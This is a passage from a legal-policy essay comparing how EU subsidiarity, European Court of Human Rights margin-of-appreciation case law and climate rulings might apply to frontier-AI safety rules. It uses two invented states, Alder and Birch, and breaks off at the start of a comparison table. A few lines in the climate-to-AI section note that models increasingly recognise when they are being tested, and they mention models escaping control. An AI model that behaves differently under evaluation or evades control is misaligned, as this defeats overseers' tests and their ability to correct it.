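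The procedure also did not cover the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models, the part that matters most here. National parliaments had their eight weeks to review the Commission's 2021 draft, which did not include that chapter. EU lawmakers added it during the negotiations, and their amendments did not start a new eight-week period.

### What states keep once a common rule exists

A rule that passes the subsidiarity test can still let states go further if it sets a uniform floor rather than full harmonisation. Under *Tobacco Advertising*, however, an EU floor based on the internal market must also make trade easier. The Court contrasted the annulled directive with earlier ones on tar and labelling, which allowed stricter national rules but guaranteed free movement to products that met the common standard. A similar EU floor for testing would be mutual recognition with a shared minimum,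 so Alder's thirty days would bind only its own developers.

States can also still regulate whatever the common rule does not cover. *Philip Morris* confirmed that they could add requirements on aspects of cigarette packaging that the directive had not harmonised. Whether a state can add its own rule therefore depends largely on whether lawmakers left the subject open or decided that it should have no rule.

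The AI Act mostly sets uniform rules across the EU. Its first recital rules out national restrictions on developing, selling or using AI systems unless the Act expressly allows them. Among the few exceptions, states may give workers more protection when employers use AI and may set tighter limits on remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, but neither exception has much to do with catastrophic risk.

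A state that wants stricter rules than the EU's can try the opt-outs in Article 114(4) to (10) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It may ask to keep a stricter rule that it had before harmonisation, on grounds that include public security, human health and the environment. It may ask to introduce a new one only if it has new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment, and only to address a problem specific to that state that arose after the EU acted. The Commission has six months to approve or reject the request, extendable in complex cases, and the request counts as approved if the Commission does not decide in time.

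Alder could perhaps have kept an existing thirty-day weapons test, but it could hardly introduce one now, because the danger is neither mainly environmental nor specific to Alder. Requiring the problem to be specific to one state makes sense for trade, since a problem that everyone shares should have a shared answer. But a state that sees a common danger before the others do can only ask the Commission to propose a change.

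Article 114(10) offers a quicker route by letting lawmakers build a safeguard clause into the common rule. Under the AI Act's clause, a national authority can act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous, and the Commission then decides whether the measure was justified.

*Melloni* (2013) suggests that a state cannot rely on its constitution instead. An Italian court had convicted Stefano Melloni of bankruptcy fraud in his absence, and Spanish police later arrested him under a European arrest warrant. Spain's Constitutional Court had held that Spain could surrender someone convicted in this way only if he could have a new trial. EU law did not allow that condition in Melloni's case, because he had known about the trial and his lawyers had defended him at it. The Court of Justice ruled that Spain had to surrender him. It held that a state may apply a higher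 standard of rights only if this does not compromise the "primacy, unity and effectiveness of EU law".

The European Convention on Human Rights, by contrast, leaves states free to protect people more than it requires. The EU's Court of Justice denied Spain that freedom in *Melloni* because Spain's higher standard would have obstructed an Italian judgment and weakened a system in which each state relies on the others. A stricter safety test in Alder costs developers money, but it does not usually endanger anyone in Birch. The reason to forbid it would be to protect a shared market, so countries that shared safety rules but not a market would have much less reason to do so.

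### Who supervises what under the AI Act

The EU AI Act sets common rules but divides their enforcement between the Commission and national authorities. Under Article 88, only the Commission may enforce the duties on providers of general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office. National market surveillance authorities enforce the rules for most high-risk systems, such as software that screens job or university applicants. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, describes this part of the system as decentralised, with the AI Office and a board of member-state representatives coordinating it.

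The two conditions explain the split fairly well. A handful of companies make the leading models and release each one in the same form in all 27 countries. National supervisors would have to evaluate each model 27 times or rely on whichever country hosts the company's European office. The EU had tried the second arrangement in data protection, where Ireland's regulator became the lead supervisor for much of the American technology industry and other countries complained for years about slow enforcement. People who can evaluate a frontier model are also scarce, and the Act's recitals justify central supervision on the grounds that the Commission can gather expertise in one place.

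Whether a hiring tool treats applicants fairly, by contrast, depends on the local language, labour law and school certificates, which a national authority knows better. A faulty tool also mostly harms people in the country where employers use it. The main reason for common rules on hiring tools is therefore to ease trade, and the reason for national enforcement is that national authorities know local conditions. Subsidiarity can give different answers for writing an AI safety rule, testing compliance with it and punishing breaches, so it would be a mistake to assign all three to one level without considering each separately.

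The boundary between national and EU supervision can be awkward. If a French start-up builds a hiring tool on an American model, France supervises the tool and the Commission supervises the model. A French official who suspects a fault in the model cannot investigate its developer for breaching the model rules and has to ask the Commission to do it. When one company makes both the model and the system built on it, the Act has the Commission's AI Office supervise the system too.

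The Act does not cover AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. This is a limit on the powers conferred on the EU, so lawmakers never reached the subsidiarity question of which level would do better. On the subsidiarity test alone, some of these uses would be strong candidates for common rules, because an intelligence agency's hacking agent that goes wrong can damage a neighbouring country's systems as easily as a commercial one can. The exclusion applies only to exclusive uses, so a company that sells its model to the public as well as to an army still has to meet the Act's duties for the public version.

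### Uneven authorities and rival sandboxes

National enforcement requires national authorities, and many member states missed the 2 August 2025 deadline to name theirs. That November, the Commission cited these delays as one reason for proposing to postpone the duties on high-risk systems. The countries that acted chose different designs. Spain created a new AI agency, while Ireland divided the work among more than a dozen existing regulators.

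The Act as adopted in 2024 also required every member state to have a regulatory sandbox by August 2026. In a sandbox, a company tests a new system under a regulator's supervision before selling it. The idea came from financial technology, where Ahern counted 19 member states with sandboxes in 2024. She suggests the rest may have lacked expertise, staff or money, and AI regulators need more of all three because the Act covers everything from product safety to fundamental rights.

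Ahern's main worry is "sandbox arbitrage". Authorities may interpret the Act differently, and a company could choose the authority with the most generous interpretation before selling across the Union. Governments have a motive to be generous, because an early and welcoming sandbox may attract AI businesses. She wants the Commission and the board to prevent this arbitrage with common rules and guidance, while national authorities continue to run the sandboxes.

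The danger is limited because, as Ahern points out, a sandbox cannot relax the Act's requirements, and completing one creates no presumption that a product complies. She thinks many companies may not bother to apply. Companies could still gain from finding a friendly authority, because the Act protects participants from administrative fines if they follow the sandbox plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. But this benefit is mainly for companies that make high-risk systems. The developer of a frontier model cannot get a more lenient supervisor for the model by moving from Madrid to Dublin, because the Commission supervises it in both places.

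## How courts have narrowed national discretion over time, and where they have widened it

The Strasbourg judges interpret the Convention "in the light of present-day conditions", so a practice that fell within a state's margin of appreciation in one decade can be a violation in the next. A court that began by tolerating national differences on AI safety could therefore become stricter without anyone amending a treaty. The Strasbourg court has done this on other subjects, most clearly gender recognition and same-sex partnerships, but each change took more than a decade. Elsewhere the judges have left states a wide margin, or restored some of the discretion they had removed.

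### Four British cases about birth certificates

For decades British law treated transgender people inconsistently. The National Health Service paid for gender reassignment surgery, and patients could change their names, passports and driving licences. But officials regarded the birth register as a historical record and would not amend it after a transition. A trans woman therefore remained a man under marriage law, had to wait until 65 for a state pension that other women received at 60, and revealed her past whenever she had to show her birth certificate.

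Four cases about this reached judgment in Strasbourg in sixteen years.

| Case | Application and judgment | Private life | Right to marry | The court on other states' laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rees* | 1979, 1986 | 12–3 for Britain | Unanimous for Britain | Little common ground |
| *Cossey* | 1984, 1990 | 10–8 for Britain | 14–4 for Britain | As diverse as in 1986 |
| *Sheffield and Horsham* | 1993, 1998 | 11–9 for Britain | 18–2 for Britain | No common approach to the consequences |
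| *Christine Goodwin* | 1995, 2002 | Unanimous for Goodwin | Unanimous for Goodwin | A clear international trend |

In *Rees*, the European Court of Human Rights observed that some states let people change their legal sex, on conditions of varying strictness, while others did not. The court gave Britain wide discretion because the law seemed to be "in a transitional stage", and it was unwilling to make Britain rebuild its whole registration system. But it added that Britain should keep the need for reform under review as science and society developed.

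In *Cossey* (1990), Caroline Cossey asked the European Court of Human Rights to reconsider *Rees*. The court said it would depart from a precedent only for "cogent reasons", such as social change, and that it saw none. It repeated its advice from *Rees* to keep the law under review, which two of the dissenting judges called "meagre consolation". Three other dissenters, Palm, Foighel and Pekkanen (1990), took that advice more seriously, describing it in their *Joint Dissenting Opinion* as unusual but important. Two years later, the court found a violation in a French case because French law burdened the applicant more heavily than British law did, but it left its British rulings in place.

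By the time of *Sheffield and Horsham v. the United Kingdom* (1998), more European countries allowed people to change their legal sex. Liberty, a British human rights organisation, gave the court a survey of 37 countries. Twenty-three allowed some change to the birth certificate, and only Albania, Andorra, Ireland and the United Kingdom expressly prohibited it. The majority answered that the survey did not reveal a common approach to the consequences of a change of legal sex, for example in marriage, parenthood or data protection. Seven dissenters argued that the court should not look for agreement on those details, which countries with different traditions would naturally settle differently, but should consider how many countries had given some legal recognition when Britain had given none.

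The majority complained that Britain had apparently taken no steps to review its law. Sir John Freeland, the British judge, joined the 11–9 majority "after much hesitation" and warned that continued inaction, together with developments elsewhere, could tip the balance.

### What changed between 1998 and 2002

Christine Goodwin won all seventeen votes four years later, even though the European Court of Human Rights accepted that states still had no common approach to the consequences of recognition, the point on which Sheffield and Horsham had lost. The Court now found this "hardly surprising" among 43 countries. It gave more weight to the continuing trend towards recognition, and also considered court decisions in Australia and New Zealand.

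Researchers also still disagreed about what causes someone to be transgender. In 1998, the majority had counted that uncertainty in Britain's favour, but in 2002 the court thought it mattered much less, since health services across Europe recognised and treated the condition. On both points, the judges mostly adopted the reasoning of the 1998 dissenters.

Some of the change came from Britain. In April 2000, a government working group set out options for reform that included full legal recognition, which made it hard for ministers to argue that the difficulties were insuperable. The government then failed to act on the report. The court had also changed. A new full-time court replaced the old part-time one in November 1998, and Luzius Wildhaber, who had dissented in *Sheffield and Horsham*, presided over *Goodwin*. Because so many of the judges were new, it would be misleading to attribute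 the result purely to convergence among states.

The court left Britain free to choose "the appropriate means" of recognition, and Parliament did so in the Gender Recognition Act 2004. The judges were firmer about marriage, although fewer states agreed on it, with only 54% letting trans people marry in their new gender. Britain's rule prevented Goodwin from marrying any man, and the court held that no margin could extend to barring someone completely from exercising a right. It awarded her legal costs but no damages, noting that similar complaints had fallen within Britain's margin until 1998.

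### Same-sex partnerships

The court reasoned similarly about same-sex couples. In *Schalk and Kopf v. Austria* (2010), two men lost their challenge to Austria's refusal to let them marry. The judges accepted for the first time that a same-sex couple has a "family life" under the Convention. But only 19 of the 47 member states then offered such couples marriage or a registered partnership, so the court described the area as one of evolving rights without an established consensus and let states decide when to legislate.

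When the European Court of Human Rights decided *Oliari v. Italy* in 2015, 24 of the Council of Europe's 47 member states legally recognised same-sex couples. The court found that Italy had violated the European Convention on Human Rights by not doing so. It relied heavily on conditions in Italy, where the Constitutional Court had already called on parliament to protect same-sex couples and parliament had not acted. Italy introduced civil unions the next year. By *Fedotova v. Russia* (2023), 30 states recognised same-sex couples, and the court extended the duty to all member states by fourteen votes to three. They must offer some form of legal recognition but can choose between marriage and something else. Russia had already left the Council of Europe, so the ruling matters mainly for the states that remain.

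### How a margin closes

In both lines of cases, the court first ruled for the state but warned that the answer might change. More states then changed their laws. Evidence from inside the country, such as the British working group's report or the Italian Constitutional Court's calls for legislation, undermined the government's reasons for waiting. Finally, the court held that the state had to act but let it choose how. This took sixteen years for gender recognition, from *Rees* to *Goodwin*, and thirteen for partnerships, from *Schalk and Kopf* to *Fedotova*.

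The court's rulings also help bring states into agreement. In *International Courts as Agents of Legal Change*, Helfer and Voeten (2014) matched its rulings on lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender issues with the laws of every Council of Europe state. To separate the court's influence from the general trend toward more liberal attitudes, they also tracked policies on which it had not ruled. A judgment against one country made reform substantially more likely in the others. The effect was especially large where the public was less accepting, provided that national courts could use the judgment to strike down laws or the government was not ideologically opposed. In *Walking Back Human Rights in Europe*, Helfer and Voeten (2022) estimated that a judgment led, on average, to five additional countries adopting such a policy within five years, and eight within ten.

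So the judges themselves helped create some of the convergence they later cite, but they rarely rely on it to expand a right. In *Shaping Rights Through European Consensus or Trend*, Martenet (2024) found that a consensus or trend had shaped the content of a right in about 27 of 424 judgments, or roughly 6%, over 25 years of the Grand Chamber, the seventeen-judge panel that hears the most important cases. Gender recognition illustrates how a margin closes, but this happens less often than that example might suggest.

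### Crucifixes, veils and prisoners' votes

Soile Lautsi objected to the crucifixes in her sons' state school in Italy. In 2009, a seven-judge chamber of the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found a violation. Ten governments intervened on Italy's side when the case went to the Grand Chamber, which reversed the ruling in 2011 by fifteen votes to two. It called the crucifix an "essentially passive symbol", found no European consensus on religious symbols in state schools, and left Italy to decide whether to display crucifixes in its classrooms.

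In *S.A.S. v. France* (2014), a Muslim woman challenged the French ban on covering the face in public. Only France and Belgium, out of 47 member states, had such a ban, but the court upheld France's, again by fifteen to two, accepting that France could protect the conditions for "living together". It reasoned that Europe had no consensus against a ban because other countries were still debating the question. The two dissenters thought the absence of a ban in the other 45 states strongly suggested a consensus.

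The proportions are hard to reconcile. In *Sheffield and Horsham*, 62% of the surveyed states were not enough to defeat Britain's margin. In *Oliari*, 51% helped to defeat Italy's, and in *S.A.S.*, 96% did not defeat France's. The majority's view in *S.A.S.* has some merit, because a state may lack a ban simply because the issue has never come up. Likewise, if most governments had no rule on the internal deployment of frontier AI models, a judge could not infer that they had considered the matter and chosen not to regulate it.

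The court first narrowed national discretion over prisoners' votes and later widened it. In *Hirst v. the United Kingdom (No. 2)* (2005), it ruled by twelve votes to five that Britain could not bar all convicted prisoners from voting. Most states had no such blanket ban, but the judges added that even the lack of a common European approach would not by itself settle the issue. British politicians were furious, and in February 2011 the House of Commons voted 234 to 22 to keep the ban.

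The next year, Britain intervened in an Italian case, *Scoppola v. Italy (No. 3)*, to argue that *Hirst* was wrong. The Grand Chamber reaffirmed *Hirst* but ruled for Italy by sixteen votes to one. It accepted Italy's automatic voting ban for people sentenced to three years or more, although an earlier ruling against Austria had suggested that a judge should consider whether the ban suited the individual prisoner. The lone dissenter thought that little of *Hirst* was left. Britain eventually made small administrative changes, mostly for prisoners on temporary release, and in 2018 the government representatives who monitor compliance closed the case.

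In the prisoner voting cases, the court had several reasons to treat Italy differently, since Italy's ban depended on the length of the sentence and ex-prisoners could apply to have their vote restored. The cases also fit quite well with the view that the court went further than states would accept and then faced a backlash, but that isn't the only explanation. A determined government did manage to delay reform for thirteen years and make a much smaller change than the original judgment seemed to require.

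### Governments ask for more deference

In April 2012, a month before *Scoppola*, the member states met in Brighton at Britain's invitation to discuss reforming the court. In their declaration, they encouraged the judges to give prominence to subsidiarity and the margin of appreciation and to apply both consistently. They also proposed writing both into the Convention.

Protocol 15 amended the preamble to the European Convention on Human Rights in August 2021, after every member state had ratified it. The preamble now affirms that, under the principle of subsidiarity, states have the primary responsibility for securing rights and "enjoy a margin of appreciation", subject to the court's supervision. Subsidiarity has a looser meaning here than in EU law, with no two-part test of which level can achieve an aim better. *Legal Change in Times of Backlash* explains that it means national authorities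 have the greater responsibility for protecting rights. The legal change was modest, because the court had already developed both ideas and the preamble confirms its power of review, but the political message was stronger.

Migration has since become the main dispute. In May 2025, the leaders of nine states, led by Denmark and Italy, published a letter arguing that the European Court of Human Rights had extended the Convention too far and made it too hard to expel foreign criminals. Alain Berset, the Council of Europe's secretary general, defended the court's independence. By December, 27 of the 46 member states had jointly asked for a different balance, and governments had begun work on a political declaration about migration and the Convention for their meeting in Chișinău in May 2026.

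### Whether the court has become more deferential

The European Court of Human Rights has openly overruled precedents to expand rights but never to favour a government, so any retreat from those rights is hard to measure. For a study first published in 2020, Helfer, Voeten and two assistants read the separate opinions in nearly 400 Grand Chamber judgments from 1999 to 2018. They looked for "walking back dissents", which accused the majority of overturning or disregarding earlier case law to a government's benefit. These dissents accompanied 24% of judgments between 1999 and 2005, and 40% between 2012 and 2018. The increase remained after Helfer and Voeten allowed for the possibility that cases had become harder or more contested.

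Dissenting judges have reasons to exaggerate, as Helfer and Voeten acknowledge, and the majority may see a clarification where the minority sees a retreat. Stone Sweet, Sandholtz and Andenas challenged the study's claim that the reform conferences, particularly Brighton, had changed how the court decides cases in *Dissenting Opinions and Rights Protection in the European Court* (2021). Helfer and Voeten defended the claim in *Walking Back Dissents on the European Court of Human Rights* (2021). The conferences' declarations can support either side, because they also expressed strong collective support for the court.

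Stiansen and Voeten (2020), in *Backlash and Judicial Restraint*, recorded which governments had criticised the court at the reform conferences. They then compared how its rulings changed in cases against those states with how they changed in comparable cases against others. The court found fewer violations by the established democracies that had criticised it. They also found evidence that some governments had recently appointed more deferential judges. These outcomes are better evidence than a count of dissents because they do not depend on how strongly the outvoted judges objected. They still cannot entirely rule out that those states had begun to treat people better.

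Mikael Madsen's *Rebalancing European Human Rights* (2018) compared the court's language on subsidiarity and the margin before and after the Brighton Declaration, and concluded that the declaration had made a difference. More recent work suggests that the difference varies by subject. Yildiz and Yüksel (2025), in *International Courts and Selective Restraint in Times of Backlash*, argue that the court holds back on the issues that matter most to governments and carries on as usual elsewhere. *International Courts and the Use of Selective Restraint in Times of Backlash* describes data on torture and ill-treatment rulings from 1967 to 2023. These rulings are a useful test because the ban on torture has no exceptions and should leave the least room for politics. A commentary from SIPA, Columbia University's school of public policy, concludes that the court stepped back from progressive rulings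 on refugees and asylum seekers after the conferences.

Selective restraint would explain how the court could decide *Fedotova* as it did two years after Protocol 15 took effect. The court has kept expanding some rights, including in its climate judgments, while treating its most powerful critics more carefully.

### Whether judges could set a floor for frontier AI in time

If Birch, the invented country with the ten-day weapons test, had signed the Convention and then abolished its test, a resident who complained to the court in Strasbourg could expect to wait years for a ruling. The applicants in the four British cases waited between five and seven and a half years, and in three of those cases the court only advised keeping the law under review. At the rate Heim and Koessler report, frontier training compute would grow about 250-fold in four years, the time between *Sheffield and Horsham*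 and *Goodwin*. By the time the court ruled on Birch, the models that prompted the complaint would be obsolete, and the test might be too.

The court would probably apply a different standard to a model that helps people make pathogens than it did to gender recognition, which was a contested social question. Such a model threatens lives, and judges do not need to count national laws before they protect life. But the court would not act much faster. In *Öneryıldız*, the final judgment came eleven years after the rubbish tip exploded. The court can order interim measures within days, but it reserves them for imminent and irreparable harm, typically to stop a state from deporting someone. A resident of Birch would struggle to show that a particular model was about to injure them.

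Political resistance would be a further difficulty. France and Britain, two of the likelier European homes for frontier developers, are established democracies whose support the court needs. If Stiansen and Voeten are right, the court is most inclined to accommodate complaints from such governments. A ruling that forced one of them to delay a national champion's model might meet the same resistance as *Hirst*.

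Judges are better placed to confirm a minimum standard that most states have already adopted. If 40 of the 46 member states required a weapons test, the court could require the other six to do the same while letting them choose the method, much as it let Britain choose how to recognise Goodwin's gender. A single judgment might then lead several countries to reform, as Helfer and Voeten found. That influence probably wouldn't extend beyond Europe, because it depends partly on national courts that can apply the court's rulings, and American and Chinese courts have no duty to do so.

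Governments that want a floor soon will have to negotiate it themselves. In the British cases, the court asked Britain three times to keep its law under review but never set a deadline, and Britain let sixteen years pass. An agreement on testing could instead set the date of each review in advance and specify who may update the technical details. The AI Act already does some of this by letting the Commission change the compute threshold without a new law.

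## Climate rulings that fix the goal and leave the means open

Climate change is the closest parallel to frontier AI that courts have ruled on, because greenhouse gases from any country harm people in every country. When the European Court of Human Rights considered states' climate duties, governments had already negotiated a common goal. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, they undertook to hold global warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. The court split the margin of appreciation, giving states little freedom over the goal and a lot over how to reach it.

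### The Swiss women's case

Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz is an association of more than 2,000 women in Switzerland, with an average age of 73. Heatwaves are especially dangerous for older women, and one member collapsed in her doctor's waiting room on a hot day in 2015. The next year, the association and several members asked the Swiss government to cut emissions to at least 25% below their 1990 level by 2020. Swiss law required only a 20% cut. The environment ministry and two levels of courts rejected the request without examining its merits. The highest court thought there was still time to avert dangerous warming.

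In *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found by sixteen votes to one that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life. It also held unanimously that the Swiss courts should have heard the association that brought the case. The judges rejected the complaints of four of its members because they did not want to let anyone affected by climate change bring a challenge to general policy, but they allowed the association to act on its members' behalf.

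In paragraph 543, the court gave states reduced discretion over their commitment to fighting climate change and the targets they set, but wide discretion over the means. Switzerland could choose, for example, between taxing petrol and subsidising heat pumps, but it could not decide against tackling climate change. The court's reasons included the gravity of the threat, the risk of irreversible damage, and the states' own treaty commitments and poor record of acting on them. It also cited the harm that emissions do beyond the borders of the state that produces them.

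Paragraph 550 lists what the court will look for when it checks whether a state has stayed within its margin:

- a timetable for reaching carbon neutrality, with a carbon budget (the total the country will still emit on the way) or an equivalent figure;
- intermediate targets that could plausibly lead there, by sector or some other method;
- evidence of whether the state is meeting its targets;
- regular updates to the targets, based on the best available evidence;
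- timely and consistent action in passing and carrying out the necessary laws.

The judges assess the list as a whole, so one weakness does not necessarily put a state in breach. They also expect the state to publish the relevant studies and consider the views of people at risk.

Switzerland's emissions between 2013 and 2020 averaged only about 11% below the 1990 level. Voters rejected a new climate law in 2021, and parliament then passed a stopgap that ran out in 2024. A later law set targets from 2031, leaving none for 2025 to 2030. Switzerland also had no carbon budget, and the government argued that no established method existed for calculating one. The court doubted that any regulation could be effective without a quantified budget. The association had estimated that, if everyone in the world had an equal share, Switzerland could emit 0.44 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 onwards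 and leave a 67% chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. A path close to the country's planned cuts would use that up by about 2034, sixteen years before its net-zero date.

### Small contributions and people abroad

Switzerland produces about a thousandth of the world's greenhouse gases, and its government questioned how much one state could do about a global problem. The court answered that each state has its own share of responsibility, which depends on its capabilities and not on what other states do. It applied the test it uses for dangerous industries, under which it is enough that a measure the state failed to take had a real prospect of reducing the harm.

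A government that hosts an AI developer could expect the same answer if it argued that a foreign rival would build the same model anyway. But the answer is stronger for climate, because every tonne of emissions avoided reduces warming slightly. Suppose Birch, the invented country with the ten-day weapons test, blocks a dangerous model and a developer elsewhere releases an equivalent a month later. Birch has delayed the danger by a month, which helps if hospitals and software companies use the time to prepare but otherwise achieves little.

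On the day of the Swiss judgment, the court also dismissed *Duarte Agostinho*, a case six young people from Portugal had brought against their own country and 32 others. The court found that the applicants had not first gone to the Portuguese courts and that they were outside the jurisdiction of the 31 other states still in the case (Eckes, 2025, *Strengthening democracy beyond majoritarianism*). The judges feared that if emissions alone created jurisdiction, states would owe Convention duties to people almost anywhere in the world.

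Harm abroad helps narrow a state's margin, but the people abroad who suffer it cannot bring a case. This matters less for climate, because a Swiss pensioner who wins deeper emissions cuts also protects a teenager in Lisbon. Domestic lawsuits over AI will not always protect people abroad in this way. If a developer in Birch sells a model only to foreign customers and it damages only foreign computers, there may be nobody in Birch with a reason to sue.

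### What states owe each other

States can bring claims against each other under an older rule of international law, the no-harm rule, which forbids a state to let activities on its territory cause serious damage in another. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that had damaged crops and trees in Washington State. It awarded compensation and imposed controls on the smelter. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained to the International Court of Justice, the UN's court, about a mill on Uruguay's side of a shared river. The court found that Uruguay had failed to notify Argentina properly, but not that the mill had polluted the river unlawfully. It held that a state must assess the environmental impact of a project that may do significant harm across a border, and left the content of the assessment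 to national law. The modern rule requires due diligence, meaning the measures reasonably expected of a state to prevent harm to others, rather than a guarantee that no harm will occur.

The International Court of Justice applied this rule to greenhouse gases in a July 2025 advisory opinion, published by the UN as *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025). The fifteen judges were unanimous and described the standard of due diligence as stringent. Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* explains that the standard includes precautionary measures, risk assessments and cooperation with other states. The standard applies even to countries outside the climate treaties. A state may be responsible if it fails to take the regulatory measures needed to limit private companies' emissions, according to a passage quoted in ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*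 (2025).

The opinion also limits countries' freedom to set their own targets. Under the Paris Agreement, each party submits a plan with its own emissions target, called a "nationally determined contribution", but the court described the parties' discretion over these plans as "limited". According to CAUL OER Collective's *The ICJ’s Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States*, each contribution must reflect the country's highest possible ambition, and all the contributions together must be capable of meeting the temperature goal. The standard for each country depends in part on its past emissions, according to IISD's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025).

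The court treated preparing and submitting a plan as an obligation of result and carrying it out as an obligation of conduct. A country that submits no plan is therefore in breach however hard it tried, but one that misses its target is in breach only if it did not make the effort that due diligence requires.

Unlike the two European doctrines, the no-harm rule binds China and the United States, even though the United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026. The rule would be hard to enforce against either country, because the opinion is not binding and neither accepts the court's general jurisdiction over disputes. A state harmed by a foreign AI model would also have to show that a rule developed for smoke and rivers covers damage done by software.

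### The backlash in Switzerland

Tim Eicke, the British judge, was the only dissenter on the climate duty. He agreed that the Swiss courts should have heard the association, but thought the majority had gone "well beyond" the limits on reinterpreting the Convention. He also worried that lawsuits would distract governments from making climate policy. In June 2024, both chambers of the Swiss parliament declared that the country was already doing enough.

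Eckes defends the court, arguing that elections favour short-term interests and give little voice to the people who will suffer most from climate change later. In her view, a court that makes governments set and justify targets therefore strengthens democracy. Her argument works best if the court leaves the level of ambition to voters, and it is unclear whether it did. Chris Hilson, in Verfassungsblog's *The Meaning of Carbon Budget within a Wide Margin of Appreciation* (2024), points out that "carbon budget" can mean either a cap that a country derives from its own targets or the country's fair share of what the whole world can still emit. The first is a matter of sound procedure, while the second would let judges decide how ambitious a country must be. Hilson thinks the court probably meant the first, since it linked budgets to the wide margin of appreciation, but left itself room to move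 towards the second.

Later events support that reading. The Committee of Ministers, in which the member states' governments supervise compliance, has reviewed the case three times and kept it open, according to Greenpeace Schweiz's *KlimaSeniorinnen-Urteil* (2026). Six months after the judgment, Switzerland had asked the committee to close the case. In September 2025, the committee welcomed new Swiss legislation that filled the gap before 2031 and noted that Switzerland had quantified its future emissions "by a method of its choice" (*H46-37 Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland*, 2025). The association objected in its *Fourth communication in accordance with Rule 9* (2026) that this figure was only a projection of existing policy, showing how much Switzerland intended to emit rather than how much it was entitled to emit.

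The association also quoted Reto Burkard, Switzerland's top climate official, who had told a conference that the country would miss its 2030 targets "massively". A third of the planned cuts, 34 million tonnes, were supposed to come from projects abroad, which had so far delivered 13,649 tonnes.

The committee had invited Switzerland to consider an independent body to monitor its climate policy. The government declined in September 2026, part of what Boillet and Blattner (2026), in *Death by a Thousand Cuts*, describe as a pattern of resistance. Ticinonews' *Il Consiglio d'Europa sollecita Berna dopo la condanna della CEDU* (2026) reports that on 4 December the committee asked Switzerland to explain how it would meet the 2030 targets, but welcomed an outside review the government had commissioned. The next review is due by December 2027, eleven years after the women first wrote to their government.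 The judgment led Switzerland to legislate, but the country is not yet on course to meet its targets.

Later cases have also concentrated on procedure. In October 2025, the Strasbourg court ruled for Norway in a challenge by Greenpeace Nordic and others to oil exploration licences in the Barents Sea. It held that a state must assess a project's emissions, including those from burning the oil abroad, before approving extraction, but accepted that Norway could do this at a later stage of licensing. Two months later, a court in the Swiss canton of Zug agreed to hear a claim by residents of an Indonesian island against Holcim, a Swiss cement company. That gives people abroad a possible route to compensation, though from a company rather than a state.

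### Testing the split on AI

Suppose Alder, which requires thirty days of testing, and Birch agree that no model on sale may give a novice usable help with a biological weapon. Each then chooses its own test. This looks like the climate arrangement, with a fixed goal and open means.

The climate arrangement works because progress can be measured however a country achieves it. A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever it comes from, so scientists can add up the tonnes and compare the total with an agreed temperature goal. AI safety has no unit for adding the danger of one model to that of another. Training compute, the nearest thing to one, is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. Governments have also not agreed how much risk is acceptable, so a judge would have no equivalent of the Paris commitments to hold Birch to.

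Leaving the means open can also let a country choose how to measure its own success. Birch would have that choice if it could pick any test, because its ten-day test is both its way of preventing harm and the main evidence that the model is safe. Switzerland similarly based its emissions figure on a projection of its own policy, but outsiders could at least compare that figure with a global budget. Alder has nothing to compare Birch's test result with unless it can examine the model itself.

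Some AI obligations could still take the form of results.

| Obligation | Result or procedure | What the rule could require |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Result | The authority receives a report within a set number of hours |
| Labels and published risk summaries | Result | The label or summary is there when the model goes on sale |
| Security of model weights | Partly a result | Hired attackers with a stated budget fail to copy the weights |
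| Dangerous capabilities | Partly a result | On a named test, novices do no better with the model than with a search engine |
| Keeping a model under control | Procedure | The developer tests and monitors the model, and outsiders review the evidence |
| Internal deployment | Procedure | The developer assesses the risks before use and reports them regularly |
| Overall level of risk | Procedure | The developer explains what risk it accepts and why |

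The obligations that are easiest to define by their results do the least to prevent harm directly. For example, a developer can meet a deadline for reporting a disaster without having done anything to prevent it. For weight security, the obvious result to require is "no theft", but a regulator cannot verify that because a competent thief may leave no trace. A staged attack is a better measure, although it only covers attackers like the ones the regulator hired. A limit on dangerous capabilities is likewise only as reliable as the test specified in the rule, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

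A limit on overall risk would be the closest equivalent of a temperature goal. Aviation regulators use such a limit when they expect a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can support that figure with component failure data and records from decades of flights. Frontier developers have no comparable record for a model escaping control, and they replace their models every few months. A law could set the same number for AI, but nobody could tell whether a developer had met it.

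A developer can follow every required procedure and still release a dangerous model. If the model's weights are open, the release can't be undone, whereas a country that misses an emissions target can cut faster afterwards. But a procedural duty can still be demanding. Under a stringent standard of due diligence, Birch's ten-day test might be reasonable when adopted, but keeping it would become a breach once researchers had shown that it missed serious dangers and that a better test was available. Paragraph 550's requirements to show evidence and keep targets up to date would carry over to AI quite easily, because neither requires a common unit of measurement.

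Climate law also began without a numerical goal. In 1992, governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate without saying how much warming that meant. They first wrote a temperature goal into a treaty in 2015.

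## How far frontier AI laws differ at the end of 2026

The EU, South Korea, California, New York and Illinois now have binding safety laws aimed at frontier models, though none of them did at the start of 2024. China also regulates its developers, but under rules written mostly for public chatbots. A judge at the European Court of Human Rights deciding how much discretion to leave these governments would compare what their laws require, as the court compared DNA databases in *S. and Marper*.

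The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A code of practice, finished in 2025, supplies the details. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The European column below combines the requirements of the Act and the code.

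| | EU | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | China | South Korea (AI Basic Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
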